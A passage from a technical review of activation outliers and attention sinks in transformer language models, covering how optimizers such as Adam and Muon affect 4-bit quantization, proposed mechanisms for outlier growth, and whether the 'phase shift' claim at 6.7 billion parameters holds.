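OrthoAdam has to carry out additional rotations at every step, and Shampoo and SOAP need more memory and computation than Adam. Muon, an optimizer released in 2024, avoids most of this cost. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $\mathbf{G}$, which one can write as $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$. The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are directions, and the diagonal of $\mathbf{\Sigma}$ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon approximately sets all of the strengths to 1:

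$$\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$$

Rotating the gradient by $\mathbf{R}$ changes $\mathbf{U}$ to $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{U}$ and the step to $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top$, which is the old step rotated in the same way. Muon therefore does not favor single channels over other directions.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested whether this is enough to prevent outliers. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Besides the optimizer, they varied two parts of the model, a normalization layer with a single learned weight and a pair of trainable matrices. The matrices, one after the input embeddings and one before the output layer, can spread large embedding values over many channels. The last column gives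 perplexity after simple rounding of the weights, activations and stored attention data to 4 bits.

| Optimizer and design | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus single-weight normalization | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
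| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus embedding matrices | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Models trained with Muon usually still use Adam for the embeddings. This setup lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%, while using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered it by 80%. Adam can therefore cause large outliers throughout a model even if it trains only the embeddings, so a model described as trained with Muon may still have severe outliers.

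The two design changes account for most of the remaining improvement. The table has no model with both changes trained entirely with Adam, so it can't show how much of the final result depends on Muon. In *From Attention to Activation*, Adam with single-weight normalization still left a kurtosis of 140, which suggests that changing the optimizer is necessary. However, that experiment did not include the embedding matrices.

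Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full combination on 1 trillion tokens, and excess kurtosis stayed low throughout. After 4-bit quantization, the model averaged 35.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 26.5 for one trained with Adam, which mostly scored close to chance. Training took only about 2% longer than with Adam. The run is strong evidence that a model can be trained for a long time without developing outliers. However, the model had 1.4 billion parameters, well below the size at which Dettmers and colleagues reported their shift, and the team did not test larger models.

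### Changing to Muon after training

Muon may not remove outliers that are already there. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image-text model that had been trained with AdamW. Very large activations remained in the feed-forward layer they examined, whether they fine-tuned with AdamW or Muon.

This makes sense, because if an optimizer's update rule does not favor the axes, nothing in the rule specifically removes an existing alignment with them. The experiment does not show that Muon causes such outliers when it trains a model from scratch.

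A correction to *Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) states that the training software had replaced both Muon and Adam with AdamW. The paper's original finding, that language models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy at 4 bits than models fine-tuned with Adam, is therefore unreliable.

### Fewer outliers but more damage

The study in which Vlassis and colleagues found that outliers did not predict 4-bit damage covered six optimizers. The table gives average accuracy on three standard tests after rounding, for models that had the same loss at each size beforehand. (They trained the largest size with only three of the optimizers.)

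| Optimizer | 125M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15% | 55.17% | 59.22% | 62.51% |
| Shampoo | 45.68% | 55.65% | 59.26% | 63.88% |
| Muon | 45.23% | 50.60% | 50.00% | 47.75% |
| SOAP | 46.35% | 50.91% | 46.22% | not tested |
| Scion | 46.04% | 52.14% | 53.74% | not tested |
| PSGD | 47.39% | 54.01% | 52.11% | not tested |

Muon gave the lowest max-to-median ratios, but its largest model did far worse than those trained with AdamW or Shampoo. Shampoo gave the highest ratios, yet its models held up best from 350 million parameters upward.

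The high ratios for Shampoo seem to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, who found that it reduced outliers. However, Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio only near the output, and the most extreme outliers that He and colleagues found were rarely in the last layers. The models also had different designs. The two studies' results for SOAP are more consistent. At 125 million parameters, the size that He and colleagues quantized, SOAP also beats AdamW in the table above. It falls behind only in larger models, so a promising result at that size may not hold for the larger models that people want to compress.

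To explain why outliers failed to predict the damage, Vlassis and colleagues followed the rounding error through each model. For layer $\ell$, they divided the squared relative error $R_\ell$ into three parts:

$$R_\ell = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ is error inherited from earlier layers, $B_\ell$ is error the layer adds through its own rounding, and $C_\ell$ is the interaction between them. Outliers mainly increase $B_\ell$, but $A_\ell$ made up most of the total in nearly every case.

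An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has ten layers, and each adds 1 unit of error and multiplies the inherited error by 1.3. In another ten-layer model, each layer adds 2 units but passes on the inherited error unchanged. Ignoring the interaction, the first model ends with about 43 units of error and the second with 20, although each layer of the first adds half as much new error.

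Linear layers trained with Muon amplified inherited error more than those trained with any other optimizer in the study, while those trained with AdamW and Shampoo amplified it least. Vlassis and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for Muon's poor results.

### Whether the large directions disappear

An optimizer that produces a kurtosis near 3 may only have stopped the large directions in the hidden state from lining up with single channels, without removing them. In the shared-rotation model, for example, the same vectors had a kurtosis of 3 in one set of coordinates and a far higher kurtosis in another.

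An identity from He and colleagues makes this precise. If one scales the matrix of hidden states $\mathbf{X}$, with $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, so that its mean square is 1, then

$$n^2 d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) + \sum_{i\ne j}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side depends only on the lengths of the tokens' vectors and how closely they point in the same direction, and a rotation changes neither. The second term on the left measures how strongly different channels vary together. When a rotation lowers kurtosis, that term must rise by the same amount.

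For example, suppose a model has four channels and every token's vector is (2, 0, 0, 0). The kurtosis is 4, the maximum. A rotation can turn every vector into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the minimum kurtosis of 1. The vectors are still identical to each other and have length 2, but no channel is larger than the others.

Some evidence suggests that much of the new optimizers' effect comes from this kind of spreading. In the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 from *From Attention to Activation*, the largest activation at ordinary tokens averaged 3,801 with Adam, so the whole vector's average length was at least that. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the largest activation averaged 333 and the kurtosis was 3.1. Assuming that the activations follow a bell curve and that the model has the 1,024 channels usual for a GPT-2 of this size, the average length was still about 3,100. At the first token, however, the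 same calculation gives a drop in length from at least 40,196 to about 3,600, which spreading can't explain. These estimates are only suggestive, because normalization lets the hidden state's overall scale change without affecting the predictions.

Quantization experiments support the same conclusion. When Park and colleagues rounded their Adam-trained model to 4 bits, its perplexity was 14,476. QuaRot, a method that rotates the activations of a finished model before rounding, reduced this to 16.62. Rotation cannot remove large directions, so most of the damage came from their alignment with single channels. QuaRot also lowered the 4-bit perplexity of the model trained without outliers, but by much less, from 45.92 to 14.38.

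That model still had attention sinks. In Adam-trained models, the attention heads responsible for sinks had very large values in a few channels, but in this model the large values were spread over many. Apparently, a model can perform the same function without concentrating it in a few channels. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also suggests that the function matters. In its experiments, models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected part of the hidden state for producing the answer, and training created massive activations there too. Those activations were again in fixed coordinates, but the experiments tested the model's design, so they don't show whether a different optimizer would have spread the activations out.

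Muon could go further than spreading because it gives every direction in a weight matrix's update about the same strength, which may keep a few directions from dominating. Chavan and colleagues found some evidence that dominant directions contribute to outliers. In two of the three SigLIP2 layers they analysed, the three strongest directions of the weight matrix produced at least 95% of the largest activation, but in the third they produced only 6%. Penalizing the strongest directions during fine-tuning made the outliers much smaller. They studied activations inside the feed-forward blocks of an image model, so their findings may not apply to a language model's hidden state.

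The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ measure the size of the hidden state along its main directions and don't change under rotation, so they would help show how OrthoAdam and Muon affect the large directions. If a model trained with either optimizer had the same few dominant eigenvalues as one trained with Adam, the optimizer would only have spread the large directions over more channels. If the eigenvalues were much more even, the optimizer would have prevented those directions from growing.

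## Mechanisms proposed for why outliers grow

Adam helps explain why large values collect in single channels, but not why the hidden state contains such large values. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which could all be partly right. Large values may arise because the vectors of different tokens become too similar, because attention heads must put unneeded attention somewhere, or because a large value protects a heavily attended token from strong gradients.

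### Tokens with similar vectors

He and colleagues connect outliers to similarity between tokens through the same identity that shows what a rotation does to kurtosis. To derive it, scale the matrix of hidden states $\mathbf{X}$ so that its mean square is 1. This leaves kurtosis unchanged and makes the denominator in its formula 1. The diagonal entry of $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ for channel $j$ is the sum of that channel's squared values, or $n s_j^2$, so

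$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4 = \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_j (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})_{jj}^2$$

For a symmetric matrix, the squared entries add up to the trace of the matrix multiplied by itself. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so

$$\sum_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})_{ij}^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}) = \mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(\mathbf{x}_\alpha\cdot\mathbf{x}_\beta)^2$$

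where $\mathbf{x}_\alpha$ is the vector of token $\alpha$. Separating the diagonal entries on the left gives the identity:

$$n^2 d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) + \sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(\mathbf{x}_\alpha\cdot\mathbf{x}_\beta)^2$$

The right side is larger when tokens point in similar directions. With two tokens and two channels, the identity works out as follows:

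| First token | Second token | Right side | Kurtosis | Second term on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 16 | 1 | 8 |

The second term can't be negative, so the similarity between tokens' vectors puts an upper bound on kurtosis. If all the vectors have the same length, the bound is $d$ times the average squared cosine of the angle between them. For instance, a kurtosis of 522 among 768 channels requires an average squared cosine of at least 0.68.

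Deep transformers tend to make token vectors more alike from layer to layer, at least before training. In the extreme case, known as rank collapse, tokens become indistinguishable in the deeper layers. He et al. argue that this increasing similarity raises the right side of the identity and so tends to raise kurtosis. They acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous, because the second term could account for the whole increase, as in the last row of the table.

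The identity also doesn't show which side is the cause. A channel that is 60 at every token would itself make the tokens similar. And one token with a massive activation is enough to make kurtosis high without any similarity between different tokens, because the right side includes each token's product with itself.

The measurements fit the argument but don't show whether similarity between tokens causes outliers or the reverse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the worst outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8, and the two peaked at about the same time in training. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which scaling down each block's output before adding it to the hidden state kept tokens more distinct and made the outliers smaller, particularly in early layers.

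### Training without normalization layers

He and colleagues also asked whether normalization layers cause outliers. Changing the type of normalization made little difference. Outliers appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version with no learned weights, which had the highest kurtosis of the three.

Transformers are normally hard to train without normalization layers, so the Outlier Protected block replaces those layers with other changes. It scales down the output of each attention and feed-forward block, by an amount that depends on the number of layers in the model, to keep the hidden state from growing too fast. It also normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, because attention can otherwise collapse onto single tokens and destabilize training. An optional third change rescales the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function.

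The new design learned as well as the standard one. At 1.2 billion parameters, both reached a perplexity of 13.9 on books, but kurtosis in the new design stayed at about 20 or less, up to 10,000 times lower than in the standard design. In a longer run of 90 billion tokens, the new design's kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout.

The team then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens. Average kurtosis passed 600 in the standard design and peaked below 10 in the new one. The two designs had matching loss. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$ had kept kurtosis equally low at this size, but made learning much slower. Training used less than one token per parameter, so the result doesn't show that outliers would stay small over trillions of tokens.

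Quantization also degraded the new design less than the standard one. With Adam's default settings, quantizing a 125-million-parameter model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 15.64 to 16.01 with the new design and from 16.00 to 63.4 with the standard design. When the new design was combined with SOAP, perplexity rose from 14.71 to 14.87.

These experiments are strong evidence that normalization layers contribute to outliers, but weaker evidence that they do so by making tokens similar, because the new block changes several things at once. One of those changes, making block outputs smaller, reduces outliers even in the standard design.

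### Attention heads with nothing to do

The second explanation depends on softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful. The head computes a score from the match between one token's query and another's key, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses those weights to add up the tokens' values. When no token is useful, the head can therefore leave the hidden state almost unchanged by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero.

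Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found this pattern in BERT-base. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two late layers were at separators, full stops and commas. The head they examined gave most of its attention to those tokens, which had very small values. They proposed that outliers grow in four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts nearly all its attention on a few uninformative tokens with small values.
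2. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so pushing the other weights close to zero takes a very large gap between attention scores.
3. Normalization shrinks whatever enters the attention block, so the previous feed-forward block has to produce an extremely large value to create that gap.
4. Softmax always passes back some gradient in favour of a wider gap, so outliers keep growing the longer training lasts.

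The fourth step could slow down as training continues. If 127 of 128 tokens have the same score, the remaining token's score must be 9.4 higher to receive 99% of the attention and 14.1 higher to receive 99.99%. The gradient shrinks as the other tokens receive less attention, so under plain gradient descent this gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of training time. The middle layers of Pythia show a similarly slow climb, although Adam would amplify such small gradients and make the gap grow faster.

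To test the idea, Bondarenko and colleagues gave heads two easier ways to do nothing. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at zero:

$$p' = \mathrm{clip}(1.03\,p - 0.03,\;0,\;1)$$

Any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly 0. Gated attention instead multiplies the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
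|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125M | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125M | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT, 125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3B | Ordinary | 12.13 | 428 | 989.6 |
| OPT, 1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 29.95 |

When a variant of clipping let BERT's attention weights reach exactly 1 but not exactly 0, the largest activation stayed at about 740. This further supports the explanation, since the ability to give some tokens no attention seems to be the important part.

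Giving attention heads an easy way to do nothing reduces outliers but does not always prevent them. Clipping made the OPT model worse at 8 bits, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. Gating helped less at 1.3 billion parameters, where 8-bit perplexity was still more than twice the original. He and colleagues later found that with gated attention, kurtosis was 4.5 under the original training settings but reached 28.8 without dropout.

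### How a large value marks a token

The attention explanation requires heads to distinguish the attention sink from other tokens, and massive activations make this easy. After normalization, a token with enormous values in two channels has almost the same vector in any text, so its key can point in a fixed direction that matches most queries.

Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations, tested whether the exact values of these activations carry information. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in one layer made the model's perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. The model depends on the large values, but they act as constants across inputs.

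The team then trained a GPT-2 in which every head had an additional learned key and value that didn't belong to any token. Its massive activations disappeared, with no loss of performance. This was a small model, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports a similar result and narrows down the cause. Its main experiments use a Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average:

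| Attention | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Softmax with an additional learned key, value fixed at zero | 0% | 3.72 | No |
| Softmax with only an additional learned value | 17.5% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 | No |
| Sigmoid, weights scaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 | Yes |

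The two sigmoid rows differ only in whether the weights must sum to 1, so they are the clearest evidence that this constraint produces both attention sinks and massive activations. At 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without the constraint again prevented massive activations, and its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax.

Sinks formed early in the small model, appearing between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and then becoming more pronounced. Lower learning rates delayed them, and they disappeared when the researchers greatly reduced the amount of training text. The first token is usually the sink because it is the only one that all the others can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, the fifth token became the sink in a GPT-2 model whose first ten tokens could all attend to one another.

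Large training runs confirm that gating reduces attention sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also lowered perplexity and let the smaller model train at a learning rate at which the version without gating diverged.

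### Channels that are large at every token

Attention sinks don't account for outlier features, which are large at most tokens. In *From Attention to Activation*, replacing softmax with softmax-1 nearly eliminated first-token sinks in GPT-2 but didn't lower kurtosis at other tokens. GPT-OSS has persistent outlier channels even though its attention includes learned sinks, which remove the need to use a real token as a sink.

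Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose that these persistent channels have a similar function in RMSNorm. The layer divides a token's vector by its overall size, so one large channel shrinks all the others. If 4,095 channels have size 1 and the last has size 64, the ordinary channels shrink to about 0.7, or to about 0.1 if the last has size 640. A model could use such a channel to scale down a token's other features before they enter a block.

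This would help explain why removing normalization layers reduces outliers, since a large channel would no longer shrink the others. It would also explain why the learned weights on the large channels can be so small, because a large channel could shrink the others through the normalization layer's division while adding little to the block's input.

Neither version easily explains why some massive activations are so extreme. Suppose a token has one channel at 260 and the other 4,095 at 0.2. RMSNorm scales the large channel to 63.9. If that channel were at 2,600 instead, RMSNorm would scale it to 64.0. The other channels would be ten times smaller after normalization, but they were already close to zero, so the block's input would barely change.

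### Gradients that collect on one token

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how each parameter should change. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed maximum activations.) A head's output at token $t$ is $\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\mathbf{v}_s$, where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that $t$ gives to token $s$ and $\mathbf{v}_s$ is the value of $s$. The gradient for that value is therefore

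$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{y}_t}\mathcal{L}$$

During backpropagation, each token's value vector receives gradients from the outputs that attended to it, weighted by how much attention they gave it. If 2,048 tokens each give the first token half of their attention, its weights add up to 1,024, while the average token's add up to 1. The gradient reaching the first token's value vector would be about 1,024 times that of a single output if all the outputs' gradients pointed in the same direction, and about 23 times if they were unrelated.

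Chen and colleagues measured the gradient at the first token in models they had trained and in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the attention values, and some through the keys.

A large activation reduces this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Doubling the vector that enters RMSNorm leaves the output unchanged, so a nudge of a given size has half the effect. For a vector $\mathbf{h}$ with root mean square $\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h})$,

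$$\|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}\| \le \frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h})}\,\|\nabla_{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})}\mathcal{L}\|$$

Two massive activations of about 2,600 and 1,500, as in LLaMA2-7B, give a token an rms of about 47. A token with a median activation magnitude of 0.2 would have an rms of about 0.3 if its activations followed a bell curve. The large values would therefore make the gradient roughly 150 times smaller, which could offset even the strongest concentration that the team measured. This gives a reason for the values to be so extreme, which the attention explanation does not.

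It also leads to a prediction: reducing the gradient some other way should shrink massive activations without removing sinks. The team tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by

$$\phi = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + C}$$

Here $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Long values pass almost unchanged, but a value whose squared length is $C/9$ shrinks to a tenth of its length. Sink tokens usually have short values, so V-scale weakens their gradients the most. In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the first token's typical gradient from about 40 times the average of other early tokens to 5.6 times. The first token's activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. The same happened to activations and sinks at 1 billion parameters.

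V-scale also changes the model's forward computation, so another 300-million-parameter model was trained with only its gradients changed. Massive activations again shrank and most sinks remained. This is the best evidence for the gradient explanation, because the forward computation was the same as in an ordinary model.

The theory is less clear on how training produces large activations, since training reduces the loss, not the size of gradients. Geometry may explain part of this. RMSNorm's output doesn't change when only the length of its input vector changes, so the gradient passed back through the layer is perpendicular to that vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, a step of 1 increases a length of 10 to about 10.05. Strong gradients would then lengthen the vector until its length weakened them. This explanation is only approximate, because training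 updates weights rather than hidden states, and gradients also arrive by paths that bypass the normalization layer.

Attention sinks and massive activations don't always increase together. Weight decay limits massive activations, but in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, raising its coefficient from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 15% to 41%.

### Total size or a single channel

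If the gradient explanation is right, the gradient should depend on a token's total size, not on any one channel. McClendon and colleagues tested this by zeroing large channels one at a time and measuring the gradient and the rms. If the gradient is proportional to 1/rms, the product of the two should stay constant. The product was 0.94 when they removed the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 when they removed others.

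The result is consistent with the prediction, but the test is weak. Removing the largest channel changed the RMS by only about 5%, so the product would have changed by only about 5% even if the gradient had stayed the same.

A more convincing experiment used their 51-million-parameter model. They enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, raising the token's rms by the same amount each time, and then continued training. The model lost 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, although one change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much as the other. When they enlarged a small random channel, the model lost only about 20%. Training seems to regulate the token's total size, at least in a small model whose largest channels aren't yet much larger than the rest.

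In the larger Pythia-410M, attention to the sink also depends on several channels. Partway through training, removing any one of the three leading channels reduced this attention by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

The decline in the small model shows that something limits large activations. The gradient explanation's formula gives a size large enough to control the gradient but does not penalize larger sizes. McClendon and colleagues point out that the explanation therefore predicts neither a peak nor a decline.

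### Single channels and model size

None of the three explanations shows why large values align with individual channels. Rotating the hidden state changes neither the similarity between tokens nor the rms of a token's vector, and an attention head could detect a sink from a direction spread over a thousand channels as easily as from a single channel. Something else must cause the alignment, and the best-supported candidate is the Adam optimizer. He et al. suggest that extreme outliers come from combining normalization layers, which encourage large values, with an optimizer that treats each parameter separately.

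The explanations also don't predict a threshold at 6.7 billion parameters, or at any other size. When tokens are similar, the maximum kurtosis rises in proportion to width, and deeper models have more layers in which tokens can become alike, but both effects are gradual. *From Attention to Activation* similarly predicts that kurtosis rises with width when one channel dominates the vector. With a moderate outlier, kurtosis can instead fall as width increases. If ordinary activations have a typical size of 1, a single channel with a value of 10 gives a kurtosis of about 13 among 768 channels but only about 5 among 4,096.

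The attention explanation applies to softmax transformers of any size. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found attention sinks even in Pythia-14M, and Pythia was the only one of the five model families it compared in which larger models tended to have more sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues expected outliers to grow with longer training. Developers usually train large models for longer, so large models could look different for that reason alone.

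If the gradient explanation is right, outlier growth should depend more on the length of the training passages than on the number of parameters, because each additional token that attends to the sink adds to the sink's gradient. Training models of the same size on equal amounts of text, but with different passage lengths, would test this directly.

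## Whether "phase shift" describes the change

None of the proposed mechanisms predicts a sudden change at a particular model size, so the case for a phase shift depends on the measurements that Dettmers and colleagues published in 2022. Those measurements show a large jump, but they cover only ten models, and "phase shift" means more than a jump between two of them.

### What the term claims

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system when some condition passes a critical value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews the usual terms. The condition, such as temperature, is the control parameter, and the quantity that distinguishes the two states is the order parameter. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils, for example, its density drops by a factor of about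 1,600. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously but starts to follow a different law. Iron, for example, has no magnetization of its own above about 770°C. As it cools below that temperature, its magnetization grows from zero, in the simplest theory as the square root of how far the temperature is below the critical value.

A steep curve is not enough. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the change must become sharp in some limit, usually as the system grows. An invented formula for a system of $n$ parts shows what this means:

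$$m_n(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-n(s-s_c)}}$$

Here $s$ is the control parameter and $s_c$ is its critical value. Going from 10% to 90% requires changing $s$ by about $4.4/n$, which is 0.44 with ten parts and 0.0044 with a thousand.

For outlier features, the natural order parameter is the share of layers that have them, and the control parameter is the number of model parameters. But the number of model parameters is also the size of the system, so one can't increase the system's size while holding the control parameter fixed. A stricter test would vary something else, such as weight decay, in models of several widths and check whether the change is sharper in the wider ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

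Many AI researchers use the term more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, uses it for cases where a relatively small increase in scale or training time changes behaviour qualitatively. The review adds that a model's behaviour and its internals may change at different times, or one more abruptly than the other.

Dettmers uses the term in a similar way. (In physics, a phase shift is strictly an offset between two waves, but the 2022 paper uses "phase shift" and "phase transition" interchangeably.) In the blog post, emergence begins gradually, as outliers become larger and more numerous while perplexity falls. The phase shift follows, when outliers suddenly occur in all layers and the layers coordinate through a few channels. The last stage is a change in how the transformer itself works, but the evidence for it is thin. Readers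 can check the first two stages against the published table, where coverage should change suddenly with size and smoothly with perplexity.

### One model family at a time

The narrowest version of the size claim, that the change happens between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, depends on comparing GPT-J with a Fairseq model. They differ by only 12% in size, but they come from different developers, and smaller models already differ by developer. Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model has outliers in 64% of its layers, while OpenAI's slightly larger GPT-2 has them in 41%. Part of the jump from 62% of layers in GPT-J to 100% in the Fairseq model could therefore have nothing to do with size. Among the smaller models, outlier magnitude also depended more on the developer than on size.

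Meta's five models allow a cleaner comparison. The last column shows how much 8-bit arithmetic raised perplexity when each row of the hidden states and each column of the weights had its own scale:

| Fairseq model | Perplexity | Layers with outliers | Token positions with outliers | Median magnitude of the most common outlier | Rise in perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.7 | 25% | 22% | 23 | 10.19 |
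| 1.3B | 15.9 | 64% | 47% | 21 | 0.91 |
| 2.7B | 14.4 | 52% | 18% | 16 | 0.55 |
| 6.7B | 13.3 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 0.83 |
| 13B | 12.5 | 100% | 73% | 58 | 4.03 |

No model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters was measured, so coverage could have reached 100% anywhere in that range, in one step or gradually. The 6.7 billion figure is the size of the first model measured after the change, which may have happened at a smaller size.

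The rise is steep, but how steep depends heavily on one model. From 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, coverage grows at a rate of about 38 points per tenfold increase in size. From 2.7 to 6.7 billion the rate is 122 points, about three times as fast. But the 2.7-billion-parameter model has lower coverage than the model half its size. Leave it out, and the rate from 1.3 to 6.7 billion is 51 points per tenfold increase, not much faster than before. (Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the true rate might be higher.)

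Chance is another possible explanation, because the table has only one training run per model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested them on longer problems. Results from different random seeds fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous score. If outlier coverage behaved the same way, a smooth trend could look like a step. Suppose the probability that a model has outliers in every layer is 10% at 1.3 billion parameters, 30% at 2.7 billion, 70% at 6.7 billion and 90% at 13 billion. One run at each size would have a 74% chance of showing a clean step, with partial coverage in all the smaller models and full coverage in all the larger ones. The step would come most often at 6.7 billion parameters. Nobody has measured these probabilities for outliers.

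### The same jump against perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues argue that emergence looks smooth when plotted against perplexity. Within Meta's family, the change of axis can't make much difference. Perplexity falls every time size increases, so the models stay in the same order and only the spacing between them changes. Coverage still goes straight from 52% to 100% as perplexity falls from 14.4 to 13.3.

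Adding the other developers' models doesn't make the rise smooth either. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 14.4, 13.8 and 13.3, coverage goes from 64% to 52%, 62% and 100%, so all of the net increase comes in the last half point of perplexity. On linear axes, the gap between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model takes up about 5% of the range of sizes but only 2% of the range of perplexities, so by this measure the jump is more abrupt when plotted against perplexity than against size.

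The paper describes the relationship as exponential, but the two exponential curves tried here fit its figures poorly. A curve through the smallest GPT-2 (25% at a perplexity of 33.5) and the 6.7-billion-parameter model (100% at 13.3) predicts 97% for GPT-J, whose actual coverage is 62%. A steeper curve that rises from a floor of 25% can pass through both GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but it predicts 27% at a perplexity of 15.9, where the actual figure is 64%.

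The published curves look smoother than the data because they are splines drawn to pass near the points, with four segments for model size and nine for perplexity.

The number of outlier channels doesn't jump on either axis, since the models on both sides of the supposed shift have six. Apart from ties, the count rises steadily as perplexity improves. The blog post overstates this relationship by calling the count strictly proportional to perplexity, because the count grows sevenfold while perplexity falls by a factor of 2.7.

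### How a cut-off can create a jump

Coverage depends on a cut-off, because a layer counts only if a value in it reaches a magnitude of 6. This can turn steady growth into a jump. Suppose the size of an outlier channel varies between layers, spread evenly from 20% below its average $\mu$ to 20% above. The share of layers above 6 is then

$$\frac{1.2\mu - 6}{0.4\mu} = 3 - \frac{15}{\mu} \qquad \text{for } 5 \le \mu \le 7.5$$

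At an average of 5, no layer exceeds the cut-off. At 7.5, all of them do. If the average doubles with every tenfold increase in model size, coverage looks like this for three different cut-offs:

| Parameters | Average magnitude | Layers above 3 | Layers above 6 | Layers above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2B | 3.1 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
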